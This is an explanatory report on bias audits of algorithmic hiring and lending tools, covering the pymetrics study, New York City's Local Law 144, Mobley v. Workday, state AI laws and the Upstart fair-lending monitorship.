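*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines how real applicants fared, using 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each application was scored from 0 to 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Recruiters were unlikely to look at those, because each position received about 2,400 applications on average.

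Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, the most selected group, and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is

0.525 ÷ 0.583 = 0.90

which is comfortably above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for false alarms from running hundreds of tests. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

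| Group | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If the classifiers had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The average gap was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in the pooled data, which puts these jobs, taken together, well below the four-fifths threshold.

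Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs. One classifier recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White applicants, for a ratio of 0.67. The other recommends 60 from each group. The pooled rates are 50% and 60%, for a ratio of 0.83, so the vendor passes although one of its two classifiers fails. In the real data, even grouping jobs by broad occupation hid the disparities in every group except architecture and engineering.

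The 1978 federal guidelines apply the ratio to each job because they are meant to identify an employer that discriminates. A fair classifier at a warehouse does not help someone whom a bank's classifier rejects. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women might match, but both jobs would deserve scrutiny. New York City's rules nonetheless let auditors pool a vendor's data from several employers. Pymetrics' testing guide was closer to the federal approach, since it told staff to repeat the calculation for each position at each location.

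Testing by job has a cost, which is that small samples can hide real disparities. The study uses the statistic

z = (difference in selection rates) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. Before the correction for multiple tests, a difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a classifier recommends 58% of 200 White applicants and 44% of 50 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.76, but z is only about 1.8, so the position isn't counted. With twice as many applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be about 2.5. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested.

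### Why models that passed could still fail

Pooling explains why earlier analysis missed these disparities, but it doesn't explain how they arose, since pymetrics tested every model individually before release.

The most likely cause, which the auditors had worried about, is that pymetrics ran its test on past players, who may have differed from the applicants for a particular job in ways that affected their scores. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that a model passes such a test only on a particular dataset, so one that passes in New York City may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. They also warn that a vendor can make its model pass by adding well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the test data. Nothing suggests that pymetrics did this, but even an honest vendor has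 to guess who will apply.

Other causes are possible. The data cover 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many models served several jobs, each with its own applicants. Some clients also asked for changes to the standard bias tests. Yearly checks were supposed to catch both kinds of failure, and pymetrics said it would then retire the model and train a new one. Even if that worked, the failing model might already have screened a year's applicants.

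The employers behind the 82 positions didn't get the legal protection that the marketing implied, because the relevant legal comparison is among their own applicants. If they had insisted on good evidence for their own defense, they would have wanted job-by-job results from real applicants, as would anyone trying to reduce the disparity. This complicates the idea that legal cover displaced performance.

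### Did the constraint reduce bias?

Bommasani and colleagues had no comparison models trained without the four-fifths constraint, so they can't say how large the disparities would have been otherwise. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so their results don't show that any employer broke the law. Some of the jobs were probably outside US law, since London is the most common city in the data.

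Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. According to the study, this probably makes its count too low, because it hides affected applicants and leaves many positions with too little data to test. The selection rates could be wrong in either direction if people who reported their race played the games differently from those who didn't. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. An employer worried about creating evidence against itself might refuse, but others may have refused because they already had the information.

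The study's only figure for racial discrimination in ordinary hiring is in a footnote. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found that 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That figure is lower than 10.6% but measures something different. Kline's team made the applications equally appealing apart from traits such as the name, so a gap in callbacks reflects how employers treated race. pymetrics' applicants were real people whose game results may have differed for many reasons. An employer that ignored names could still have an impact ratio below 0.8. Some of the employers in Kline's study probably used algorithms too.

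The constraint probably reduced bias somewhat. In the 2020 audit, it blocked or corrected models built from skewed employee data, and roughly nine in ten testable positions showed no significant adverse impact against Black applicants. Brookings notes that cognitive ability tests, a common alternative, can have dramatic racial disparities. We don't know how much the constraint helped, but pymetrics could find out fairly easily. It stores applicants' game results, and for this study it scored about 1,000 people with 495 of its models, so it could retrain some of those models without the constraint and score the same people again.

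The company's openness is also evidence that it wanted more than the appearance of fairness. It let independent researchers publish whatever they found, after a 30-day review used only to remove confidential information. A vendor selling only legal cover would have had little reason to take that risk. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider making access compulsory. Vendors that refused access have no comparable findings against them. In Burnat and Davidson's model, this same incentive leads the vendor to be no more open than it has to be.

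### A screening test as a training target

Raghavan and Kim explain why a vendor would aim for this number. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose hiring test has no adverse impact doesn't have to show that the test predicts job performance. Showing this is complicated and expensive, so a tool that stays above 0.8 can save the employer money even if nobody sues.

Regulators intended the ratio to help them decide which employers to examine more closely. A developer who trains a model to pass can avoid that examination without learning why one group scored lower. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that firms may do this in good faith, but say the practice can also minimize legal risk without addressing the underlying harm.

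The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that chose applicants at random would pass. Pymetrics set minimum standards for prediction, which would rule out such a model, but a model could still recommend two groups at equal rates while choosing well among one and poorly among the other. The strongest applicants in the second group would then lose out to weaker ones.

Two groups can also pass a cutoff at equal rates but be ranked unequally above it. Pymetrics tested its models at two cutoffs, but some clients sorted applicants into five tiers, and a recruiter who starts with the top tier may never reach the others.

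Raghavan and Kim still see advantages in comparing selection rates. Pymetrics' classifiers favored applicants who resembled employees the client rated highly. If managers had underrated their Black employees, a model that repeated the mistake would score as accurate. Selection rates don't depend on those ratings, so they can reveal the problem. Pressure to equalize selection rates can also lead firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison but add measures of accuracy for each group, and they would not let a passed audit protect a company from later claims.

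Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that developers have also misunderstood the law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. Courts give more weight to statistical significance, and a federal court ruled in 2021 that satisfying the rule was not an adequate defense. The 80% threshold seems to have come from a compromise in California in the early 1970s between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal agencies later used it to choose among an enormous number of complaints.

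The documentation for audit-AI, pymetrics' free bias-testing software, described a ratio of 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Watkins and Chen counted more than 20,000 downloads by February 2022. They fear that companies will treat a passing ratio as a certificate of compliance and skip the more expensive work of reducing discrimination. On their reading of the law, a passing ratio gives buyers less legal protection than they may think. It can still drive sales as long as buyers believe it protects them, and it may help them with an agency that uses the ratio to set priorities.

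The rule also affected which groups pymetrics tested for. The company was interested in checking combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, but regulators didn't recognize these as separate groups. According to Wilson and colleagues, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have created grounds for a legal dispute, so everyone agreed to leave such groups out of the audit. In the later data, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. Part of the increase over 25.9% may be an artifact, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, the rate that every other group is compared with.

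Some applicants were rejected repeatedly, a problem that discrimination law may not cover. pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone whose play suited few employers could keep being turned down. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The study can't rule out that some of these people were poor candidates for all four jobs. But unless the rejections correlate with a protected trait such as race or sex, an employer has little legal reason to ask the vendor to investigate them.

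## New York City's bias-audit law and the state laws that followed

pymetrics chose to let researchers see its results. New York City requires employers to publish some of theirs. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city. Each year they must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that a tool will evaluate them.

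The required audit is a short calculation. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, a measure that can miss gaps among the highest scorers. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

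The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the idea was that applicants would make better-informed choices and public pressure would move employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. These tests depend on how the employer uses the software, so two companies could use the same screener and only one would need an audit. While the city was writing the rules,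 civil society groups warned that employers would use this definition to exempt themselves. People who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

### One audit for many customers

The law binds employers but not vendors, although vendors usually hold the data. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers. The city's rules make this easier by letting an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

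Pooling can hide one employer's bad results, just as it hid bad results for some of pymetrics' jobs. Suppose 20 employers with equal numbers of applicants share a tool that recommends half of the men at each. If the impact ratio for women is 0.90 at 19 of them and 0.50 at the other one, the pooled ratio is 0.88, and all 20 employers can post that figure.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found signs of such sharing. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools had many identical figures, which probably came from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

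If there isn't enough real data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. An applicant would learn nothing about the tool from two of these audits, one in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

A shared audit is cheap for the vendor and convenient for its customers. It meets the visible requirement for all of them at once, even if the tool works badly for some. An employer that wanted to know how the tool performs on its own applicants would need a separate test.

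### What employers posted

Soon after the law took effect, few audits were easy to find. That September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, an article in the Cybersecurity Law Report, found five companies' results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the first systematic search, conducted that autumn. In it, 155 Cornell students looked for audits as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted audits.

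These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Others may have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

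Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every published audit over a much longer period, from July 2023 to November 2024. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the team found 2024 versions for only 13, despite the requirement to repeat the audit every year.

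The two studies seem to disagree about how biased the tools were, in large part because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial groups and their 14 combinations. If nine in every 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one.

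For the same reason, the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the cases where a comparison by race, or by race and sex together, produced a low ratio, a non-White group was selected at less than four-fifths the rate of a White group. The remaining cases had no clear pattern.

A bigger problem is that auditors often don't know applicants' race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter, using these limits for a group's selection rate:

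lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool recommends 45% of Black applicants (90 of 200) and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest published selection rate. The published ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race, and all were Black and rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 30% (90 of 300) and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 were Black and recommended, the ratio would be about 1.27.

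Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Many of the reassuring ratios could easily be wrong, though neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

Some companies still presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another audit, based only on test data, had a dashboard with a green light for every result.

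### Why an employer might not publish

An employer that posts a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Wright and colleagues point out that federal agencies have offered no safe harbor for audits done under a local law. A company's lawyers may therefore advise that ignoring the city's law is safer than obeying it.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If there is a 1% chance of a full year's fine, the expected cost of not posting an audit result is about $5,500. If losing a discrimination case would cost $2 million, and posting a bad result raised the chance of losing one by 0.3 percentage points, the expected cost of posting would be $6,000, so the employer would do better not to post. If the chance of the fine were 10%, the expected cost of not posting would be about $55,000, and the employer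 would probably do better to post. Employers with good results don't face this tradeoff, and those that can plausibly say their tools aren't covered avoid both the fine and the added legal risk.

An audit under Local Law 144 can raise an employer's chance of losing in court, which may explain why so few employers have posted one. Elsewhere, a company might buy an audit because it lowers that chance.

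Some direct evidence supports this. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with the nine low ratios among 386. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that two of the 25 companies on a crowd-sourced list had taken their audits down.

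But companies have disclosed some bad results, since about half of the audits in the larger collection include at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers may have judged the legal risk to be small, especially when the low ratio was for a very small group. Others may have obeyed the law without thinking much about lawsuits.

The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the lawyers' advice from opponents in court. It also advises them to keep organized records of their compliance, including audit results. A privileged review could lead an employer to fix a faulty audit, and perhaps a faulty tool, but applicants wouldn't learn what the lawyers found.

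### What the auditors saw

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but thought it ineffective. They described clients who wanted their results to meet the four-fifths rule, although Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. In nine interviews, auditors called the rule a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients.

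The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The employer had to persuade the vendor to provide it, and some vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. The city gave so little guidance on sampling that, according to one auditor, an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had never recorded race or sex and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

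The interviews also contain evidence that a compliance exercise can lead to better performance, as some clients did more than the law required once it had forced them to examine their tools. One auditor said that clients who had at first been "frugal" with data gave full access once early results showed a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. Several firms also sold help with data management, staff training or reducing bias, and two interviewees said this paid better than the audits. However, auditors have a commercial reason to describe their work as useful, and the interviews didn't measure whether any tool became fairer.

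### The city's enforcement

The city left enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which normally deals with matters such as unfair business practices and workers' pay. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

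The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

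All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lists of employers that had posted something. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed problems in the audits it read, but not how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The low number of complaints isn't reassuring either. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few rejected applicants could tell whether the law covered the tool that screened them.

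The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better training and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits, predict more structured enforcement. But the department's refusals suggest that the change might be modest, since an employer that posts nothing would still attract little attention.

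The department has become more aggressive since then. Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Hiring tools don't seem to have been an early priority. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) describes actions on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay.

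By autumn, AI had become more prominent. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to review their hiring tools. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

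None of this shows that more employers now comply. The search by Gerchick and colleagues ended in November 2024, before both the Comptroller's report and Levine's appointment. Repeating the search would be a good test of the incentives described above. If employers didn't post audits because they thought a fine was unlikely, the number of posted audits should rise as enforcement becomes more credible. If most employers don't use covered tools, the number should hardly change.

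### What critics gained from weak audits

One auditor Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. On this view, even poor audits were worth having because they gave outsiders something to examine.

The Comptroller's report supports this. The ACLU and Cornell researchers could compile their lists only because the law required some employers to publish audit results. The state used those lists to check the city's work, and the city promised to improve. Gerchick and colleagues have released their dataset and code, so other researchers can compare tools and auditors. Before the law, researchers would have needed a vendor to cooperate voluntarily, as pymetrics did.

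One of the auditors suggested that a published audit might also help an applicant sue. But pooled figures with missing data are weak evidence about a particular employer, and another interviewee doubted that a harmed applicant could ever meet the burden of proof. The audits have probably been more useful for criticizing the law than for identifying biased tools.

These benefits also conflict with the incentive to publish, because employers with bad results have more reason to withhold the data if critics and plaintiffs make good use of it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public repository that keeps old versions available. This would make missing and altered reports easier to notice, although an employer could still decide that its tool wasn't covered. In Burnat and Davidson's model, independent audits work because they don't need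 the audited company's cooperation, but almost every step under Local Law 144 depends on that cooperation.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California could give vendors a much stronger reason to care about results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

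Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't apply to it because it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could still be liable as an agent of its customers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of screening out applicants. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims continue.

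In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. The group could be very large. Workday said in a court filing that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

If the agency theory succeeds, vendors would share legal responsibility for discrimination with their customers. They would then have reason to monitor how their tools perform after the sale and to refuse customers who use them badly. Plaintiffs could also use a court's powers to demand data that vendors have withheld from auditors. A bias audit that met New York City's requirements would be little help against the age claim, because those audits don't have to test for age.

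But vendors might instead seek legal cover of their own. Because the ruling depends on what employers delegated, a vendor could rewrite its contracts and interface to say that the customer makes every decision, even if recruiters rarely look beyond the tool's recommendations. Courts would then have to determine how employers actually use the tool, a question that Local Law 144 leaves to employers. The vendor could also ask customers to pay its legal costs.

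### Laws that reward testing

Some states have tried to make testing legally useful. Rules from California's civil rights regulator on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims, but they don't require an audit. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded.

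California's rules weaken an employer's incentive to avoid testing for bias. Under Local Law 144, testing can produce evidence for a plaintiff, while not testing carries only a small risk of a fine. In California, failing to test can also count against the employer, and a bad result does less damage if the employer acted on it. The state's rules define an employer's agents broadly enough to include companies that screen applicants for it, which may extend the pressure to vendors. Regulators' interest was growing by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

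Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, gave companies more definite protection. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A court would presume a company had taken such care if it had a risk management program, completed yearly impact assessments and met the act's other requirements, unless the state proved otherwise. A company could also defend itself by showing it had found and fixed a violation through testing or internal review while following a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the state attorney general could enforce the act. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite.

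A company could earn the presumption largely with documents and procedures, even if its assessments did little to improve the tool. To use the defense, it would have to find a problem and fix it. The defense therefore ties legal cover more closely to performance, although it wouldn't help a company whose tests were too weak to find anything.

Texas passed a narrower law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, or if it substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar one and discovers the violation through an internal review. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

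This safe harbor probably adds little demand for bias testing. The Texas law doesn't make employers liable for unintended disparities, so they are unlikely to face the claims it protects them from. Employers may still want tests because applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal law, but the Texas safe harbor doesn't apply to those.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment and require employers to give notice when they use AI. Employers have a reason to test their systems if they think testing will prevent discrimination, but a certificate alone gives them no special protection.

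Of these approaches, California's comes closest to rewarding employers for testing well and acting on the results. Its effect will depend on whether judges examine the tests. In the federal opinions that Krieger and colleagues studied, judges often accepted an employer's procedures without asking whether they worked. An employer that expects the same treatment could still buy the cheapest audit available.

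## Upstart: fair-lending tests and the search for a less discriminatory model

Banks had a legal reason to test their models long before California gave employers one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. For almost fifty years, its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognized disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act does the same for mortgages and other home loans.

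The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax explains in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) that a lender can lose a disparate impact case even if its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The lender breaks the law if a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need about as well.

A lender therefore has a reason to pay for a search, because a record showing that it looked hard for a fairer model and found none is a good defense. If the lender finds one and doesn't use it, the record helps the plaintiff instead. How well the record protects the lender depends on which models count as good enough, and this became the main dispute in the Upstart case.

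Lenders also want evidence to show examiners. In 1997 guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned that a credit-scoring system could be illegal if the bank could replace a variable with one that predicted comparably well and produced a less discriminatory result. A bank that uses a vendor's model therefore has reason to ask the vendor for tests before an examination.

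### Reasons for a denial

ECOA also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. This was easy with a traditional scorecard, because each answer earned a fixed number of points and the lender could list the answers that lost the applicant the most points. A machine-learning model doesn't assign fixed points to each answer, so vendors sell tools that reconstruct the reasons for its decisions.

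SHAP, a common tool that Upstart has used, estimates how far each variable moved one applicant's prediction from the average. It averages the effect of adding that variable over all the orders in which the variables could be added. Suppose the average applicant has an 8% predicted chance of default and a rejected applicant has 14%. SHAP might attribute 4 points of the difference to high card balances and 3 points to a short credit history, with a steady income taking 1 point off. The notice would list the high balances and the short history.

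Such a notice can help applicants find a mistake in their credit file or learn what to improve. It doesn't change who gets a loan, and applicants can't learn from it whether the lender rejects people like them more often. The reasons listed can also depend on the tool used to identify them. SHAP tends to divide an effect between variables that carry nearly the same information, so one major reason can become two minor ones and be left off the notice. A lender that only wants legal cover has little incentive to look for this problem.

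### How a search works

Many models can predict default about equally well while approving different people, so a lender that tries enough of them may find a fairer one. To create candidates, its engineers can drop some variables or change the training settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends also comparing different types of model, which suits lenders with limited resources. The engineers record the error and the approval gap for each candidate.

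Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.80. The search finds an alternative that approves 60% and 54%, for a ratio of 0.90. For every 1,000 Black applicants, 60 more would get a loan. The lender tests both models on the same five batches of past loans, with these errors:

| Batch | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
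|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| 2 | 110 | 112 | +2 |
| 3 | 95 | 98 | +3 |
| 4 | 105 | 109 | +4 |
| 5 | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| Average | 100 | 103 | +3 |

The alternative does worse on every batch, so the lender can be fairly confident that it is less accurate, at least on loans like these. But the current model's error ranges from 90 to 110 across batches, and its average would typically vary by about 3.5 points with other batches (the standard error). A loss of 3 points is smaller than that, and the lender might never notice it in practice.

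Whether the law requires the lender to switch depends on which comparison a court prefers. Relman Colfax knew of no ruling on comparable facts.

### How the monitorship arose

Upstart, a California company, launched its lending platform in 2014. Banks and investors supply the money, and Upstart's model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. Upstart said this would help people with short credit histories.

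In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart legal cover with a "no-action" letter, saying it didn't intend to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Senator Warren's office later conducted a review and urged the bureau to end the letter, arguing that Upstart's use of educational data had a disparate impact on minority borrowers. The bureau issued a new letter in November 2020.

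The pressure had begun that February, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, joined the center in pressing the company for information.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their average admission-test scores and used their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group ranked equally, on average, with the others. The monitor did not test whether these changes helped.

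Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for Relman Colfax to test its model. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over possible fair-lending violations on its platform while the agreement lasted, and not to disparage its no-action letter. Public reports could not include the company's specific test results, and all parties would try to keep the reports from implying legal liability.

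This gave Upstart a good deal of legal cover, on the condition that it adopt the less discriminatory alternatives the monitor recommended. If it refused, the groups could sue. The arrangement resembled the audit file in the earlier arithmetic, which protects only buyers with good results. In practice, the condition was fairly weak, because the promise not to sue would expire anyway two years after the first periodic report, and the groups couldn't go to court to make Upstart adopt a recommendation.

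### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS. They estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses, then divided each group's approval rate by that of White applicants. A ratio below 0.90 was enough to start a search for alternative models. In its second report (2021), Relman Colfax justified this stricter threshold partly by arguing that engineers can adjust a credit model and measure the result, which is much harder with most hiring tests.

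In early 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Women had a smaller gap, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had favorable ratios. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 a year later. Differences in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out that combinations of variables did.

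Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor often found gaps of this size in other credit models, which partly supports Upstart's claim. Because the agreement limited disclosure, the public reports omit the actual ratio, so readers can't tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60.

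Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes the search for a fairer model. The team trained many versions of Upstart's model, ruled out most because they were too inaccurate or brought no improvement, and focused on two that remained.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

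The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4, because only Model 2 was within the 10-point standard error of Upstart's existing model. Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. The error measure also covers early repayment, so most of the lost accuracy presumably came from worse forecasts of early repayment. Those errors can cost investors money, but they don't mean lending to people who can't afford the loan.

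The profit figures may overstate the cost because the monitor calculated them by assuming that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. Any disagreement therefore counted as a mistake by the alternative model, even though the existing model seemed to predict too many defaults.

In another test, the team trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. Small differences in accuracy may disappear when a model is used on new borrowers. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the team had used some later loans to decide which variables to drop and had to test a simplified version of Upstart's model.

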